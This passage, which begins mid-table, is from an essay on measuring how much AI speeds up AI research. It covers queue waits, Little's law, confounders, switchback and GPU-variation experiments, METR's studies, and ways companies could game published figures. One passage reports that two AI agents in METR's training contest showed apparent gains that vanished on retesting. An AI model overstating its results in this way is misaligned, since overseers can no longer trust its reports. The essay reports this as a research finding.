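| B | 2 | 40 | 6 | 48 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 42 | 48 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 6 | 48 |
| Mean | 15 | 15 | 18 | 48 |

The medians of the three parts add up to 12 hours, although every experiment took 48, because the part that caused the delay varied from one experiment to the next. The means of the parts add up to the mean total time, so a breakdown should use means, with percentiles alongside to show how uneven the waits are.

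Overlapping work can count more than once. If a researcher trains the same model from five starting points at the same time, the five 24-hour jobs add up to 120 hours, but she waits only 24 for the answer. Assigning each hour of the cycle to only one part prevents this. Hands-on time is harder to measure because she may supervise several agents at once. In METR (2026), an account of an experiment on programmers' productivity, some programmers said it was hard to report how long a task took because they worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy. A researcher who supervises four experiments for two hours has spent two hours, not eight, so her hours across all experiments should add up to no more than her working day.

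Averages usually leave out experiments that nobody finished. If 80 of 100 experiments reach a decision after 3 days on average and people give up on the other 20 after 12 days, the average time is 3 days for the finished ones and 4.8 for all 100. AI assistance could widen this gap by making it easier to start experiments that nobody cares enough to finish. Averages can also mislead when experiments are recent. If a developer gives everyone a new assistant on Monday and looks on Friday at the experiments started that week, only the quick ones will have been decided. The developer should wait until nearly all of that week's experiments have closed before comparing them with an earlier week's.

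A shift towards small jobs can make the average wait fall while every kind of job waits longer. Suppose agents start submitting many small tests:

| | Small jobs | Their wait | Large jobs | Their wait | Mean wait over all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 1 hour | 50 | 20 hours | 10.5 hours |
| After | 450 | 2 hours | 50 | 30 hours | 4.8 hours |

Small jobs now wait twice as long and large jobs 50% longer, yet the mean wait has fallen by more than half because a larger share of jobs are now small. The developer could also report five times as many jobs. With the old mix, half small and half large, the mean wait would have risen from 10.5 hours to 16. Waits should therefore be reported separately for each job size, or as a mean with the mix held fixed.

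A speedup from new GPUs can be mistaken for one from AI. Suppose the full cluster grows from 10 slots to 13 in the same months that researcher time halves. Output rises from 10 decisions a day to 13, the cycle shortens from 72 hours to about 55, and the queue wait falls from 24 hours to about 19. The same 30 streams on 13 slots would have had the same output and cycle time without the assistant. Output per slot is the figure to report, and it hasn't changed. OpenAI's count of experiments per experimenter has this problem because the company's compute grew over the same period.

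### Two tests that separate the views

Correcting these errors still leaves a before-and-after comparison, in which many things change at once. A developer can learn more by changing one thing on purpose. It can change people's access to AI while the number of GPUs stays fixed, or change the number of GPUs while access to AI stays fixed. Starting from the three organisations as they are with the assistant, and assuming that the one short of analysts would go back to 10 open experiments without it, the tests should give:

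| Test | Spare GPUs | Full cluster | Short of analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the assistant away | Output 6.7 → 5; cycle 36 → 48 hours | Output 10 → 10; cycle 72 → 72 hours | Output 6 → 5; cycle 80 → 48 hours |
| Add two slots | No change | Output 10 → 12; cycle 72 → 60 hours | No change |

Taking the assistant away is hard, as METR found with programmers. From August 2025 it paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. More and more developers didn't want to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay than in an earlier study, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably contributed.

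Developers from the earlier study finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with a margin of error from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the developers and tasks missing from its data are the ones AI helps most, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how large they are.

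An employer can require researchers to work without AI, which METR couldn't do, but a company whose researchers depend on agents might lose weeks of progress, and people could quietly use the tools anyway. The company would lose less progress by giving a new assistant to some groups a few months before the rest. That measures only the improvement over the old assistant, though this is often what the company wants to know.

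If these groups share a queue, the ones with the new assistant will slow down the others and look better than they should. Jia and colleagues simulated this kind of interference by sending some jobs to servers under one rule and some under another. At 50% load, comparing the two sets of jobs gave a difference of 0.096 times the average run time, close to the true 0.092. At 95% load, it gave 0.305 when the true difference was 0.499. Sharing made the effect look too small in their simulation, while here it would look too large, but in both cases the comparison is least reliable on a nearly full cluster. A company that already divides its GPUs into separate queues for different teams could assign whole queues at random.

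The alternative is to switch the AI on and off for everyone at once. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) describes this as one of the most common ways to run tests on systems with queues, used for example by ride-hailing platforms, and finds that the usual analysis wastes information. In its model, customers see the queue length before deciding whether to join, much as researchers do. One of the paper's estimates uses how often the server is idle, because a server that always works when jobs are waiting completes work in proportion to its busy time. A developer could measure changes in idle slots as well as counting decisions, as long as job sizes stay the same.

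The effects of one period can carry over into the next. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that this can seriously bias the result and recommends ignoring a settling-in period after each switch. A group with 30 open experiments and 10 decisions a day needs about three days to work through the ones started before the switch. Month-long periods with the first week ignored would leave three weeks to count. For the organisation with spare GPUs, that means about 140 decisions with the assistant and 105 without. If decisions came at random, chance would typically shift this gap of 35 by about 16, so a single pair of months would be barely enough to detect it. Code that agents wrote in a month with the assistant would also still be useful in the next month without it, which makes the assistant look less valuable than it is.

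Changing the number of GPUs is easier. Nobody has to give up a tool, and the company can remove slots as well as add them, since its other work can use the ones it removes. Runway already moves machines between customers and research every day, so it would only need to vary the amount at random from week to week. Losing two slots wouldn't affect output at the organisation with spare GPUs, but would cut it from 10 to 8 on the full cluster. The developer would also have to track job sizes, in case researchers used extra GPUs just to run larger jobs.

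*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists other changes made at the same time as another source of error. For example, a new model might be released halfway through a GPU test. Adding the extra slots at random times helps, because the release is then unlikely to coincide with them every time.

Adding slots shows whether GPUs are scarce now, but not whether the assistant made them scarce. Taking the assistant away shows what it contributes with the present cluster, but that may change when more chips arrive. A developer could learn most by testing every combination of more or fewer GPUs and better or worse assistants. It would also need to lend the group an extra analyst at some point, because changing the number of slots would not reveal that analysis was the limit. In the organisation short of analysts, a third person who could judge results would raise output from 6 to 9.

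### What the proposed metrics would miss

Most public proposals for measuring AI's effect on research don't include waiting time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics, of which three come closest to dividing up an experiment's time and cost.

| Metric | What it would measure | How practical | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | Share of people's time spent on each activity, as judged by software that classifies what is on their screens | Moderate | Low to moderate |
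| Distribution of compute usage | Compute used for training, experiments, the company's own agents, customers and so on | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |

Time tracking misses thinking away from the screen and the mental effort of checking AI work, and employees may object to it. Companies may classify their compute differently, and a more efficient algorithm can change the share of compute in each category even if automation hasn't changed. A rising capital share might mean more automation, or just more expensive chips.

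None of the three metrics would distinguish the three organisations. Suppose researchers used to spend five hours preparing an experiment and two analysing it, and now spend two on each. Analysis rises from 29% to 50% of their work, whether or not finished results are piling up. Similarly, agents' share of the compute in use could be a tenth whether jobs are queuing or half the cluster is idle. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could be high on these metrics while a single remaining human task held back progress. Adding mean queue wait by job size and the mean time results go unread would help to find that task. The scheduler already has the data for the waits, and the results page could supply the time unread.

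METR addressed the same problem in a July 2026 post, which reviews the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research and finds fault with each kind. Benchmarks often use toy problems and have no human results for comparison. People's own estimates range from about twofold to fourfold, and the reports that contain them advise caution. Lines of code are hard to convert into research productivity, and reports of AI discoveries favour successes. Faster growth in model capabilities can be seen only once the models exist, and the contributions of people and compute have to be subtracted to isolate AI's effect.

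The post proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people start to make more progress per dollar than an AI agent. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where METR estimated that each 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. Six agents, with budgets of up to $10,000, had horizons from $0 to about $3,300. Two of them made no real improvement, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR retested them.

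Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, which supports counting compute. But cost does not measure delay. An agent that waited a day for GPUs would cost no more than one that got them immediately, as long as it used no compute while waiting. When METR let agents run experiments in parallel on four machines instead of one, they waited less between experiments, spent money on their own inference about twice as fast, and seemed slightly more ambitious. This is a small version of the test that changes compute and keeps the AI the same, but METR calls the comparison anecdotal and reports no waiting times.

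The people in the contest had a different limit. Two of the most active contributors each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their successful attempts, and one said ideas were the bottleneck. Most of their time went into ideas that failed, and one estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year just thinking and talking about possible improvements. Most of those hours fall outside the cycle time, so a group limited by ideas could have a short cycle, idle GPUs and no unread results.

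### What a company could publish, and how it could cheat

A company could publish the mean length of its cycle and each part's share of it without disclosing how many GPUs or experiments it has. It could break the figures down by broad job size and publish them a few months late. It could also report output per GPU-hour as an index, set to 100 in the first quarter.

A developer would have to be careful about which figures it publishes together, because competitors can use Little's law too. Anyone who knows that a company's cycle takes 3 days and that it has 3,000 experiments open can work out that it finishes 1,000 a day. If they also knew the average GPU-hours per experiment, they could work out the size of its research cluster. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of compute use and capital share, perhaps published only as industry totals. Developers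 could report the raw counts needed for the Little's law check in the same way, or give them to an outside auditor who publishes only whether they agree.

Companies may exaggerate how much AI has sped up their research to impress customers and investors, or, as Chan and colleagues point out, they may understate automation because they fear government intervention. Employees also have reason to distort figures that affect their standing. According to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore*, Amazon dropped a leaderboard of its employees' AI use after finding that using more AI didn't mean producing more.

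A company can reduce its recorded queue wait without shortening the whole cycle by limiting how many jobs each person may submit. The remaining jobs then wait outside the scheduler's log, as they can under Alibaba's quotas, and their wait shows up as researcher time. This is a good reason to publish the parts together with the total. Splitting one experiment into five raises the count of decisions but lowers the average GPU-hours per experiment, so these two figures should also appear together.

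Moving the recorded start of a cycle is harder to catch. If researchers write down the hypothesis only when they are ready to submit, the cycle time leaves out preparation. The number of open experiments falls by the same proportion, so Little's law still holds and the check still passes. An auditor could compare the date of each hypothesis with the date of the first code written for that experiment, or the first time someone mentioned it to an agent. If the code often came first, the recorded start is too late.
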